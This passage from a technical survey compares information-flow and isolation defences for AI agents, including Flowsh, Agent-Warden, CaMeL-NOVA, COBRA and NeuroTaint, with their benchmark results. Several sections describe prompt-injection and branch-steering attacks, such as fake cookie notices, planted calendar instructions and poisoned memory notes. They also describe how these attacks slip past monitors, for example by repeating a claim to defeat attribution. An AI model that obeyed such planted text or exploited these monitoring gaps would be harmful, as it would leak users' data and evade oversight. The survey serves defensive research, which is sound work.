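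File names have a separate label because outsiders often choose them. All the names in a folder share one label, the join of their individual labels, so a single attachment named by its sender makes a listing of the whole Downloads folder untrusted (U).

### Emailing a merged agenda the next day

Suppose a colleague, Ann, wrote an agenda that she and Ben may read, and the user has some private notes. The agent merges the two files with one command and saves the result. If the agenda is U, the notes are trusted (T), and the context starts out trusted and public, the merged file gets these labels:

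integrity: T ⊔ U ⊔ T = U
permitted readers: {anyone} ∩ {user, Ann, Ben} ∩ {user} = {user}

The next day, the user asks the agent to email the file to Ann. The new session starts with a trusted context, but opening the file brings back its label. The policy in Flowsh's tests lets data leave if it is T or if the recipient is a permitted reader. Neither condition holds, so Flowsh prompts the user. This is right because the file contains private notes. If the agent had merged the agenda with a public document instead, Ann would still be a permitted reader, and the agent could send the email without a prompt.

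Flowsh needs the stored label to tell these two cases apart. In the tests, it treated a file without a label as untrusted and readable only by the user. This default is Flowsh's strictest label, so losing a label leads to unnecessary questions, not leaks. With a laxer default, a lost label could expose the private notes.

The example assumes an email tool that reports the recipient. Flowsh's proxy identifies only the website. If the agent used a shell command to send the email through a webmail site, the proxy would treat Ann and a stranger alike. The network check in Cowork had the same weakness. Kim and colleagues provide a library that lets an agent's other tools read and store the same file labels, so an email tool can check the recipient.

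### How well Flowsh worked

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week around a calendar, and on Terminal-Bench, a public set of 89 command-line tasks. They built 19 attacks into the office tasks. In 11, the attacker wanted to overwrite a protected file that would later run code, and in the other 8, the attacker wanted to steal private data. The researchers assumed that once an attack reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

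They ran each task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. In the first four columns of results, an ideal user approves every harmless request and refuses every harmful one. In the last column, no user is available to answer requests.

| Protection | Office tasks completed | Requests per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Requests per completed task | Successful attacks, nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
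| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 0 of 40 |

The lax sandbox allows everything, so it is safe only if every command is approved first. The strict sandbox blocks all file changes and most network access.

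Flowsh made 52 approval requests during the office tasks without attacks. The ideal user approved all of them, so they were false alarms. They all came from tasks that combined untrusted data with private data, the only case in which the policy restricts sending.

In 39 of the 45 runs where an attack reached the model, the first request the user would have seen was the attack. That should help with approval fatigue, but no real users took part. Kim and colleagues say it remains unverified whether Flowsh's information helps people decide correctly.

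When no user was available to answer its questions, Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. In one failed run, the agent asked the user to confirm a meeting date instead of sending the invitation, because the date came from an email that the invitees weren't allowed to read. The bank statement caused the same problem for Thursday's meeting.

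Flowsh also ends every process when its command finishes. This accounted for 21 of the 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, because those tasks needed a process such as a server to keep running. A shell command took 412 to 982 milliseconds in Flowsh, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took only 17 to 34% longer, because the model's own work takes much longer than the shell commands.

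### How Agent-Warden follows an agent's influence

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the whole computer instead of one shell. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file or start another program. Agent-Warden attaches small monitoring programs to the kernel and builds a graph from the events they report. Its points are files and processes (running programs), and its arrows show which could have influenced which. Failed operations add no influence.

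Each point has a mark m, which is 1 if the agent may have influenced it and 0 otherwise. The agent itself starts at 1. Whenever an arrow runs from a to b, Agent-Warden updates b's mark, with ∨ meaning "or":

m(b) := m(b) ∨ m(a)

Four kinds of event pass the mark on:

| Event | Direction of influence |
|---|---|
| A process starts another process | Parent to child |
| A process writes to a file | Process to file |
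| A process reads a file | File to process |
| A process that the agent's work started comes to an end | Child to parent |

The last rule is deliberately broad. A parent process often uses its child's output in ways Agent-Warden can't observe, so Agent-Warden always marks the parent. Renaming a file doesn't change its mark.

The agent's process always has this mark, so everything the agent writes gets it too, even if the agent has read nothing from an outsider. The mark therefore identifies files the agent wrote but, unlike an integrity label, can't show whether they deserve trust.

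In the main test, an agent ran a script that wrote a temporary file, and a second process then renamed the file. An unrelated monitoring script on the same computer later read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, produced a trace that ended at the temporary file. Agent-Warden traced the file through the renaming to the monitoring script and its log in all 120 runs, which comprised 30 runs for each combination of its two storage methods and two machines.

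The researchers knew the correct graph in advance, so the test shows that the rules work as designed. The test included no attacker trying to avoid the monitor, and Agent-Warden didn't have to block anything, since it only records. Cui and colleagues also didn't measure how often Agent-Warden marks something the agent never influenced. On a workload that repeated a cycle of starting programs and writing files 1,000 times, Agent-Warden added 0.2 to 3.5% to the running time. The lowest figure is within measurement error.

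Kernel labels can also block actions. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) refuses an operation or ends the process when the labels break a rule, with 1.9 to 8.4% overhead. In a test of 190 recorded pieces of agent work, it correctly handled 86 of 114 violations and wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 permitted cases. An AI model had written the rules, and 17 of the 18 wrongful interferences happened because a rule was too broad.

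### What each system misses

| Event | Flowsh | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's command sends data to a website | Checks it first | Doesn't record it |
| The user's own program reads a file the agent wrote | Doesn't record it | Marks the program |
| A process keeps running after the agent's command | Ends it | Follows it |
| A program reads a file by mapping it into memory | Counts opening the file as reading it | Doesn't record it |
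| The agent lists a folder without opening its files | Adds the label on the names | Has no rule for names |
| The computer restarts | Keeps the label | Loses the mark |

The last row matters most for a file that the agent opens the next day. Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to the copy of the inode that Linux holds in memory. A restart clears the mark, and the kernel may also discard it when memory runs short. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing this with extended attributes, which Flowsh uses.

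A combined system could record every program on the computer and store the results on disk, but Agent-Warden's rules might then spread the mark very widely. If a backup program read one marked file, everything it wrote afterwards would be marked. Cui and colleagues also note that when a process has lost its original parent, the last rule may assign its influence to systemd, the program that starts most others on a Linux computer. Every process that systemd started from then on would inherit the mark under the first rule.

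### Files that arrived before tracking began

When someone first installs Flowsh, no files have labels, so the default applies to all of them, including the user's own notes. Under the policy from the tests, a command that reads an unlabelled file can't then contact any website without approval. An agent that looked up a name in the user's notes would have to ask before searching the web for it.

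Kim and colleagues avoided this by labelling each task's files before the test. For Terminal-Bench, they labelled every file trusted and public. The figure of 0.4 requests per task therefore applies to a computer whose files are already labelled. A user with ten years of unlabelled documents would get many more requests at first.

The user could label every file in a folder as T at once. Files added later would have no stored label, so Flowsh would give them the strict default. This would be safer than the trusted folders in Codex, where the trust extends to files that arrive later. But most folders already contain some files from other people, and the user would be vouching for those too.

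The download marks that Windows and macOS add could help find them. In *Mark of the Web*, Stevens (2025) notes that Outlook also marks the attachments it saves, and that Office opens marked documents in a restricted view. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a similar limit on macros, the small programs inside documents.

The marks have many gaps, though. Each downloading program decides whether to add one:

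- On a Mac, most apps that download files do so, but The Eclectic Light Company's *Who decides to quarantine files?* (2025) found that curl, a common command for downloading, doesn't. Agents often download files with curl.
- On Linux, where Flowsh runs, the Chromium browser used to record a file's address. Herath (2019) removed this because it gave no security guarantee and put users' privacy at risk. According to ArchWiki's *Extended attributes*, curl can record the address, but only if the user adds an option.
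- A file can reach the disk through a shared cloud folder. In *Unable to use VBA Macros in Excel* (2025), an anonymous user of Microsoft's support site describes a workbook that two people share through OneDrive and that has no mark, although either of them could have edited it.
- The mark can come too late. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) warns that another program may open a file before the downloading app has marked it. An agent that sorts new downloads as they arrive could do this.

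A missing mark is therefore no evidence that the user wrote the file. A mark supports the label U, but Flowsh's default is already U, so the mark alone changes nothing. It would be useful when labelling a folder once, since the program could label the unmarked files T after the user had checked them and leave the marked ones at U. Some of the user's own documents might then stay untrusted. The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine and the quarantine flag* (2020) reported that most marked items on a Mac were documents, usually with no known reason for the mark.

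A record of the sender would be more useful than a warning. *Guidelines for extended attributes*, a set of proposals for Linux desktops, suggests storing the web address of a download and the message ID of an email attachment. With the message ID, a program could find the original email and add its sender to the set of possible writers.

### Labels lost or out of date after copying and editing

Extended attributes are often lost when a file leaves its disk. According to cloudstreet-dev, a handbook for Mac users, the file-copying command scp drops them and the code-sharing tool git doesn't store them. Apple's iCloud Drive also strips most of them by default, according to *From quarantine to provenance* (hoakley, 2024). Apple exempts its own download mark, and other developers can protect an attribute by adding a code to its name. A label for agents would need similar support from every sync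 service the user has.

If a file comes back without its label, the strict default prevents a leak. A label that stays on a file after its contents change is more dangerous. Flowsh monitors only its own commands and trusts the rest of the user's computer. Suppose a shared file has the label T, and a sync program writes Ben's changes into it. If the program keeps the same inode, the file keeps the label T, and the agent will treat Ben's text as the user's own.

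Apple partly solves this by allowing an attribute to be tied to a file's contents, so that the attribute survives copying but not a save that may have changed the text. Flowsh could get the same effect by storing a fingerprint of the contents with each label and going back to the default whenever the contents no longer match the fingerprint. Agent-Warden's approach could catch the change as it happened, but it would have to monitor the sync program and identify whose text the program had received.

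### Commands that touch many files

Flowsh counts every file a command opens as an influence on everything the command writes. Say the agent uses one command to copy Ann's agenda into another folder and then search all of Downloads for the word "invoice". The search opens the bank statement, which only the user and the bank may read. The copied agenda then has these permitted readers:

{user, Ann, Ben} ∩ {user, bank} = {user}

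Ann can no longer receive a copy of her own agenda without the user's approval, even though the agent copied it before opening the statement. Flowsh ignores the order of file operations within a command, so the agent would have done better to copy the agenda in a separate command first. The search results would still restrict the agent's later work unless it left them in a variable, as in FIDES.

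*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of problem occurs. Its system, from Google DeepMind, is more precise than Flowsh because it tracks which files each process has read instead of using one label for the whole command. It wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. In 17 of these, the agent had run a command, such as a search of the whole disk, that opened secret files whether or not it used their contents. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls, which show that a program opened a file but not what it did with the text.

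Labels also build up over a long session. In ActPlane, starting a fresh process clears the labels it would otherwise inherit, and Zheng and colleagues recommend doing this when too many have accumulated. This is safe only if nothing from the old process influences the new one. If the model has already read a stranger's page, it can repeat part of that page in the command it gives the fresh process, and the label won't carry over.

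### Calendar events on a server

Calendar events are usually stored on a company's server, where they have no inode or extended attributes. Flowsh gives all data from one website the same label, so if the agent fetched its calendar with a shell command, events the user typed would be as untrusted as a stranger's invitations. In the tests, a separate program labelled the results from calendar and email tools.

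Labels are also lost when the agent changes a calendar event, as with Thursday's meeting, because the calendar server stores only the new time. Kim and colleagues suggest that trusted services could send a label with each response, as GitHub's tools now do for code repositories. Until calendar companies offer this, the agent's program could keep its own list of the events it has changed, with a label and a fingerprint for each. The list would work only on that computer, so an agent on the user's phone would have no labels for those events.

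## CaMeL-NOVA: planning before seeing the screen

FIDES can check an email before it goes out because the agent has to call a tool to send it. An agent that works in a web calendar only clicks and types, and the program around it may not be able to identify which click deletes an event. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL-NOVA, a system in which the agent commits to a complete plan before it looks at the screen. A stranger's text can't add a step to that plan, but it can still influence which planned steps run and where the clicks land.

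### Why a click has no fixed meaning

A policy for a named tool relies on the tool doing the same thing every time. A call to send_email always sends an email, whereas a click is only a position, and its effect depends on what is on the screen:

effect of send_email = f(recipients, text)
effect of click = f(x, y, screen)

The same click(640, 380) could log the user in, delete an event or buy headphones, depending on what the screen shows. Outsiders wrote part of the screen, so they partly control what the click does. A policy that ignores the screen has to treat every click alike, as PRUDENTIA did on WASP, where even a harmless click needed a trusted context.

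Clicks also make it harder to plan ahead. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out that many controls appear only after an earlier click, so an agent on one page can't see what it will need on the next.

One remedy is to work out what each control does before the agent uses the app. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) uses a language model to link each control to the app function it triggers. When the agent clicks, a program looks up the function at that position and applies that function's policy. Someone has to do this analysis for every app.

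### A plan written in advance

CaMeL-NOVA adapts CaMeL, an earlier system for agents with named tools. Foerster and colleagues describe CaMeL as a version of the planner and quarantined-model pattern in which the planner writes a whole program from the user's request. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line. CaMeL also tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and a policy can block a call based on these tags.

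CaMeL-NOVA keeps the fixed program but leaves out the policies, so it isolates the planner without checking taint. Writing policies takes expertise, and they would also need a way to translate clicks into meaningful actions, which the researchers leave to future work.

NOVA stands for "navigating via observation, verification and action". The planner's instructions tell it to build its program from these steps:

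1. Observe: a quarantined vision model describes the screenshot in a limited number of words.
2. Verify: a quarantined model compares that description with a guess the planner wrote in advance, such as "a calendar is open", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
3. Act: the vision model finds the position of a control that the planner described, and the interpreter clicks there. The program then checks whether the screen changed.

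The planner never receives the screenshot, the description or the answer. It finishes planning before the first screenshot, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses a new step after every tool result.

### Moving a meeting in a web calendar

Suppose the user types "Move Thursday's budget meeting to 15:00" and has already given the agent the calendar's address. A short plan might look like this:

```
describe the screen
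if check("the user's calendar is open") is not OK:
    open the calendar's address
describe the screen
if check("a cookie notice covers the page") is OK:
    click(find("the notice's accept button"))
meeting = find("the budget meeting on Thursday")
if meeting is missing:
    stop and tell the user
click(meeting)
click(find("the start time"))
type("15:00")
click(find("the Save button"))
describe the screen
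if check("the budget meeting is on Thursday at 15:00") is not OK:
    stop and tell the user
```

The address and the time come from the user, so they are trusted (T). The answers to the checks and the positions of the controls come from the screen, so they are untrusted (U).

This plan would probably fail on many real calendars because it doesn't cover a login page, a pop-up about new features or a question about notifying the guests. The planner has to anticipate each of these. Foerster and colleagues measured how much this adds to the plan, using tasks from AgentDojo and from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop applications such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor.

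| Average per plan | AgentDojo, with CaMeL | OSWorld, without NOVA's instructions | OSWorld, with CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The extra branches make the method work. On 60 OSWorld tasks, with up to three attempts at each, the agent completed 58.3% with NOVA's instructions and 18.3% without them.

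Someone can also inspect a fixed plan before it runs, but few users could check 213 lines of code. A run that reached 24 two-way branches once each would have 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible combinations of answers.

### How many tasks it completes

According to the paper's abstract, CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open-source models by up to 19%. Both figures use pass@k, which counts a task as completed if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The unprotected agents had only one attempt.

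| Vision model | Tasks in the comparison | Completed unprotected, one attempt | With CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | With CaMeL-NOVA, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it completed unprotected | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five |
| OpenCUA-32B, open | The 76 it completed unprotected | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) in five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, small and open | All 339 with an automatic check | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three |

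The 57% figure is for Claude with five attempts. With one attempt, CaMeL-NOVA completed 28% of the tasks that Claude had completed alone. This comparison somewhat understates CaMeL-NOVA's performance because it excludes tasks that only the protected agent completed. With UI-TARS, there were at least 17 such tasks, since CaMeL-NOVA completed 77 tasks and the unprotected agent completed 60.

The 19% gain is relative. OSWorld automatically counts another 30 tasks as successes, which brings UI-TARS to 90 of 369 unprotected and 107 of 369 with CaMeL-NOVA:

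107 / 90 ≈ 1.19

If both have one attempt, the gain disappears and the protected agent does slightly worse.

If every attempt at every task had the same chance p of success, pass@k would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If every attempt at every task had an independent 28.4% chance of success, five attempts would complete about 81% of the tasks. The real figure was 57%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks, and trying again often didn't help.

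Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure an upper bound. Failed attempts also matter in a real calendar because if the first one moves the wrong meeting, the calendar may notify the meeting's guests before the second begins.

The baselines are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7% in this test with 15 steps per task, but its published score with more steps was 58.1%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% with up to 100 steps and without this kind of protection, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. Tasks that long would presumably need far larger plans.

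Better planners should help, however. When nine planners tried the same 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the weakest two completed 4 each. The choice of vision model mattered much less. On the set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models finished within 3.3 percentage points of each other after five attempts.

The researchers also adapted FIDES to work from the screen. They let its planner read the results of the checks but limited how often it could reuse one variable, since repeated questions could otherwise reveal everything on the screen. This version completed 66.7% of the 60 tasks in five attempts, about the same as CaMeL-NOVA. But because it called the planner again at every step, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL-NOVA.

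### Control-flow integrity and data-flow security

CaMeL-NOVA guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow paths in its plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that the plan must come from the user's instruction and other trusted information. If u is the request and d is whatever appears on the screen, then:

P = plan(u)
run(P, d) ∈ paths(P), for every d

The planner writes the plan P without seeing the screen content d. That content can determine which path in P the agent follows, but it can't add a new path.

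Suppose a guest writes in the meeting's description that the agent should email the budget to an outside address. The calendar plan was fixed before the agent saw the screen and has no step for writing an email, so the guest's text can't add one. Training the vision model can't guarantee this, but the fixed plan does, even if the text fools the model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* called this kind of isolation the "only known robust defense" in an early version, but its revised abstract claims only that isolation provides the strongest guarantees among proposed defences.

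The guarantee is weaker for clicks than for named tools. If a plan made of named tools contains no delete_event, the agent can't delete an event. But the calendar plan contains click(find("the Save button")), and the vision model decides where the button is. If it returns the position of the Delete button, the interpreter clicks Delete, and the agent has still followed its plan. Piet and colleagues make the same objection, that choosing the program in advance doesn't determine what a click will do.

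Preventing that requires data-flow security, which protects the values that pass through the plan. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) define the goal as keeping outcomes within what the user authorised, even when those outcomes depend on untrusted data. CaMeL-NOVA doesn't guarantee this. Each position the vision model supplies is an explicit flow from the screen into an action, and each check that selects a branch is an implicit flow.

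### Steering the agent down a planned branch

In a branch steering attack, an attacker puts false content on the screen so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in its plan. The branch for closing cookie notices is an easy target because almost every plan for a web task needs one. Foerster and colleagues used an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The vision model misidentified it as a notice, so the interpreter took the branch for closing it, and the click opened a website the attacker controlled.

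The attacker can do this with one false answer and little knowledge of the user's task. Foerster and colleagues argue that serious harm is harder to cause. To divert a payment, for example, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, and at least two false answers that fit together, such as the positions of the recipient's field and the confirmation button. This argument is less reassuring for actions that take a single click. If a calendar deletes events without asking for confirmation, one wrong position could delete a meeting.

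The researchers tried two consistency checks on the vision model's answers. DOM Consistency uses another model to compare the answer with the page's underlying structure, which may show that a "notice" is inside an advertisement. Multi-Modal Consensus uses an additional model, typically from a different company, to compare the answer with the screenshot.

| Check | Attacks detected | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Harmless browser tasks with a false alarm |
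|---|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 8 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 8 |

The samples are small, and the second check faced a harder version of the attack, so the table doesn't show which check is better. Neither would be very useful in practice, because each missed about half of the attacks and disrupted more than a third of the harmless browser tasks. Both checks also failed against a second attack, in which an altered advertisement image made the vision model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it. With Multi-Modal Consensus, the agent used 6.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

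Zingrillo and colleagues later tested branch steering on a wider range of tasks, from bank transfers to medicine doses. Attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against CaMeL-NOVA and in 67 of 74 against an ordinary agent. A fixed plan therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who needs only the actions already in it.

### Checking what a click does

COBRA, the defence that Zingrillo and colleagues propose, checks the web request that a click triggers. A request is usually clearer than a click, because it goes to a particular address on the site and carries named values. Before the agent sees the screen, the planner also writes limits for each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. A program between the browser and the internet blocks any request outside those limits.

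In the calendar plan, the branch for cookie notices could be limited to the calendar's own site, so a click on a fake notice couldn't open the attacker's page. The Save step could be limited to changing the start time to 15:00. If the click landed on Delete, the browser would send a different request, and COBRA would block it.

These limits require a list of what each site's requests do. Without one, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, all 14 attacks that misused the site the agent was already on succeeded without the list, and none did with it. COBRA could not stop two other attacks because they changed only the wording of a comment the agent was allowed to post.

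None of the 199 attacks in the researchers' own benchmark succeeded against COBRA. They designed many of those attacks to test particular parts of COBRA, so attackers who look for gaps elsewhere may do better. For example, COBRA checks only web requests and calls to software tools, so it doesn't check when a desktop program deletes a file or sends email through a mail server. An agent that manages local files would need something like Flowsh's checks as well.

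The limits can also be wrong, because a model writes them. The researchers compared 30 of the model's sets of limits with sets they had written by hand, and 28 gave the right decision on every test. Of the remaining two, one blocked a permitted action and the other allowed a forbidden action.

Piet and colleagues prefer to give the planner named operations for each website instead of clicks. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, called Baya, in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Some of its operations use the site's own programming interface, and others run a fixed script of clicks. Either way, trusted code determines what the operation does, and no vision model has to find a button.

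Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, averaged over three models. An agent that could only use the browser completed 55.1%, and one that had the same operations as Baya but chose each step as it went completed 66.7%. No attack in WASP succeeded against Baya. Planning ahead improved both security and performance here, whereas CaMeL-NOVA did not improve both with a single attempt per task.

But Baya took about five and a half minutes per task, compared with one minute for the browser agent. The researchers also had to write the list of operations for each site by hand, and someone would have to update it when the site changed. A seller could still mislead the agent about which product is best, because Chow and colleagues set out only to prevent new actions.

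### Tasks whose steps are in the data

A planner that can't read the user's files can still plan many tasks that involve them, because it only has to specify what the agent will do with their contents.

| Request | Can the planner write the steps first? | What the untrusted data supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Move Thursday's meeting to the time in the agenda file | Yes | The new time, and which event matches |
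| Sort Downloads into bills, articles and work | Yes, as a loop | One of three categories for each file |
| Decline invitations that clash with meetings I've accepted | Yes, as a loop | The times of the invitations |
| Do everything on the to-do list Ann emailed | No | The actions |
| Set up this program by following the guide in its folder | No | The actions |
| Prepare for tomorrow's meetings as their descriptions ask | No | The actions |

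Piet and colleagues sorted the 860 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, in a similar way. They judged that a planner could write the steps for all of them in advance if every site had a complete list of operations. This is encouraging for websites, but benchmark tasks tend to state exactly what the user wants, while people's own files and calendars contain many requests from others.

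The planner could guess what might be on Ann's list and write a branch for each kind of item, such as booking a room, sending a file or paying a bill. Each branch would let the agent do more of what Ann asked, but it would also give anyone who could edit the list another action to trigger, such as a payment she never meant to request.

Chow and colleagues suggest a safer option for when the plan can't continue: the agent explains the problem and lets the user write a new request, so that the new instructions come from the user. With Ann's list, for example, the user would have to read it and pass on the items they wanted done. This is similar to endorsement in PRUDENTIA but requires more work from the user.

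Even a task with fixed steps can fail if a security rule blocks a value from a file. Zingrillo and colleagues ran 11 tasks in which COBRA had to ask for a missing value, such as a delivery address. With harmless records, it completed 10 of the 11 when the simulated user typed the value. When the user told it to use the address on file, it safely stopped every time without completing the task. A user who wanted the meeting moved to "the time in the agenda file" might also have to open the file and type the time.

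Other tasks are hard to plan because the agent has to explore. Foerster and colleagues give the example of finding a list of natural products on a drug information site, where the link is several pages deep and the site's search doesn't lead straight to it. Local files can cause the same problem. If a user asks for last year's lease and the file is named "tenancy agreement", an ordinary agent can search for "lease", find nothing and try another word. A planner that works in advance has to include the other word in its plan before any search has run.

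## NeuroTaint: tracing influence through paraphrase, decisions and memory

CaMeL-NOVA fixes its plan in advance, so anyone can inspect the branches where untrusted data might change what the agent does. Most agents instead choose each step after reading the result of the last one. Their logs record the text given to the model and the action it produced, but not which part of the text led to the action.

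An ordinary taint tracker follows copied data, but a language model writes new text each time, so there is often no copy to follow. An outsider's text can affect the agent's actions in ways that such a tracker would miss:

- **Rewording.** A shared agenda proposes starting the budget review "an hour later than planned", and the agent tells the guests that they are now meeting at 15:00. The message repeats none of the agenda's words.
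- **Decisions.** A colleague's file says that the office will be closed on Friday, so the agent declines every invitation for that day with the user's standard reply. The file determined the action, but the reply contains nothing from it.
- **Memory.** On Monday, the agent reads a supplier's PDF and saves a note about where to send the signed contract. On Thursday, in a new session, it follows the note. Thursday's log doesn't mention the PDF.

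NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for all three kinds of connection in an agent's logs.

### How NeuroTaint connects a source to an action

NeuroTaint builds a graph in which each point is a tool call and each arrow shows where earlier content could have gone. When the agent saves a note to its memory, NeuroTaint stores the note's source labels with it. If a later session retrieves the note, the labels come back too, much as Flowsh's labels do for files. When the agent uses a sink, NeuroTaint tests whether any of the sources that could have reached the sink actually did. Retrieving a note doesn't trigger an alarm by itself.

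The first test looks for the source's content in the sink's arguments, such as the text of an email. It tries four methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. NeuroTaint adds a random code to the text that a source returns, and checks whether the code turns up in the argument.
2. It finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 counts as a match. If the unit is a word, three shared words in a 20-word message are enough.
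3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and compares the vectors' directions. The threshold is 0.60 out of 1, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It splits a long source into pieces of a few sentences and compares each one, so that a single paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If C is the original context, C′ is the context without the source's text, and a is the agent's action, the source had an influence when:

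a(C′) ≠ a(C)

The agent would presumably not have declined Friday's invitations without the file about the office closure, so NeuroTaint would report the file as a cause. NeuroTaint prompts the model to predict what the agent would have done without the file. This takes less computation than running the agent again, but the prediction can be wrong.

The test also removes only one source at a time. If the colleague had announced the closure in both a file and an email, removing either one would change nothing, so the test could miss the influence of both. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a simple method that scores each passage by removing it. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, the method scored 93 to 97 on prompts with one copy of the relevant text, but only 54 to 69 when the prompt contained two more copies. An outsider could exploit this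 by sending the same claim twice.

### The TaintBench results

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios, with 20 for each of 20 frameworks (software toolkits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, outside content reaches or influences a sink. In the other half it doesn't, although the agent may use both a source and a sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model.

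| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms in the other 200 scenarios | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real connections that the detector found. F1 combines them in a way that gives a low score if either is low:

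F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gap was widest for content that passed between sessions or agents, where NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 connections and FIDES found 5. For influence on decisions, NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 and FIDES found 17. The results were closer for text that the agent had reworded over several steps, where NeuroTaint found 35 of 42 and FIDES found 31.

NeuroTaint's main weakness was output that resembled a source on the same topic but didn't come from it. It raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios of this kind. A personal folder contains many pairs of texts like this, such as the user's own notes on a project and a colleague's report about it. If half of the 200 unconnected scenarios had been of this kind and NeuroTaint had raised a false alarm in each, its precision would have been about 65%.

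### Whether the comparison with FIDES is fair

Cai and colleagues built both the detector and the benchmark. Two of them reviewed every scenario, and they fixed the correct answers before comparing the two systems, but they also chose which kinds of case to include. Their choice of thresholds is a bigger concern. They say that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If those are the policies for the unconnected scenarios, NeuroTaint was less likely to raise an alarm in the scenarios where any alarm would be false, and the reported precision of 0.921 is too high.

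The FIDES score is suspiciously low. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. FIDES scored lower than that. Its labels cover everything in the context, so within one session it should flag nearly every action that follows untrusted text, unless it has hidden the text from the planner. The tested version raised no alarms on four frameworks, including the two that operate web browsers. This suggests that it wasn't tracking anything on those frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses.

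FIDES blocks actions that untrusted text might have influenced, even if a later audit would find no connection, whereas NeuroTaint audits the log afterwards, when the agent may already have sent the email. The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per step, so a version that runs before the action might be practical, but Cai and colleagues did not test one.

NeuroTaint's large advantage appears only on TaintBench. On two benchmarks by other researchers, which test whether an action was unsafe rather than whether a source influenced it, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same. On the two versions of InjecAgent, which have about 1,200 scenarios each, NeuroTaint's F1 was 0.994 and 1.000, compared with 0.993 and 0.999 for FIDES. On 79 cases from ToolEmu, both had an F1 of 0.760, which is consistent with 38 correct alarms, 23 false alarms and one miss.

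NeuroTaint seems most useful for narrowing what a person or a second model has to review. Cai and colleagues passed its 203 alarms to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it which actions a security filter should block. Opus chose 179 of the 187 with a real connection and none of the 16 false alarms.

### Labelling everything or only what mattered

FIDES gives a model's output the labels of everything the model saw, a rule that Costa and colleagues call sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this is the only safe assumption at present, because tracking labels through a model is an unsolved problem. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) applies the same rule to agents' memory and files, arguing that whether a text influenced later decisions is "undecidable in general". It also doesn't let the model remove labels from its own output.

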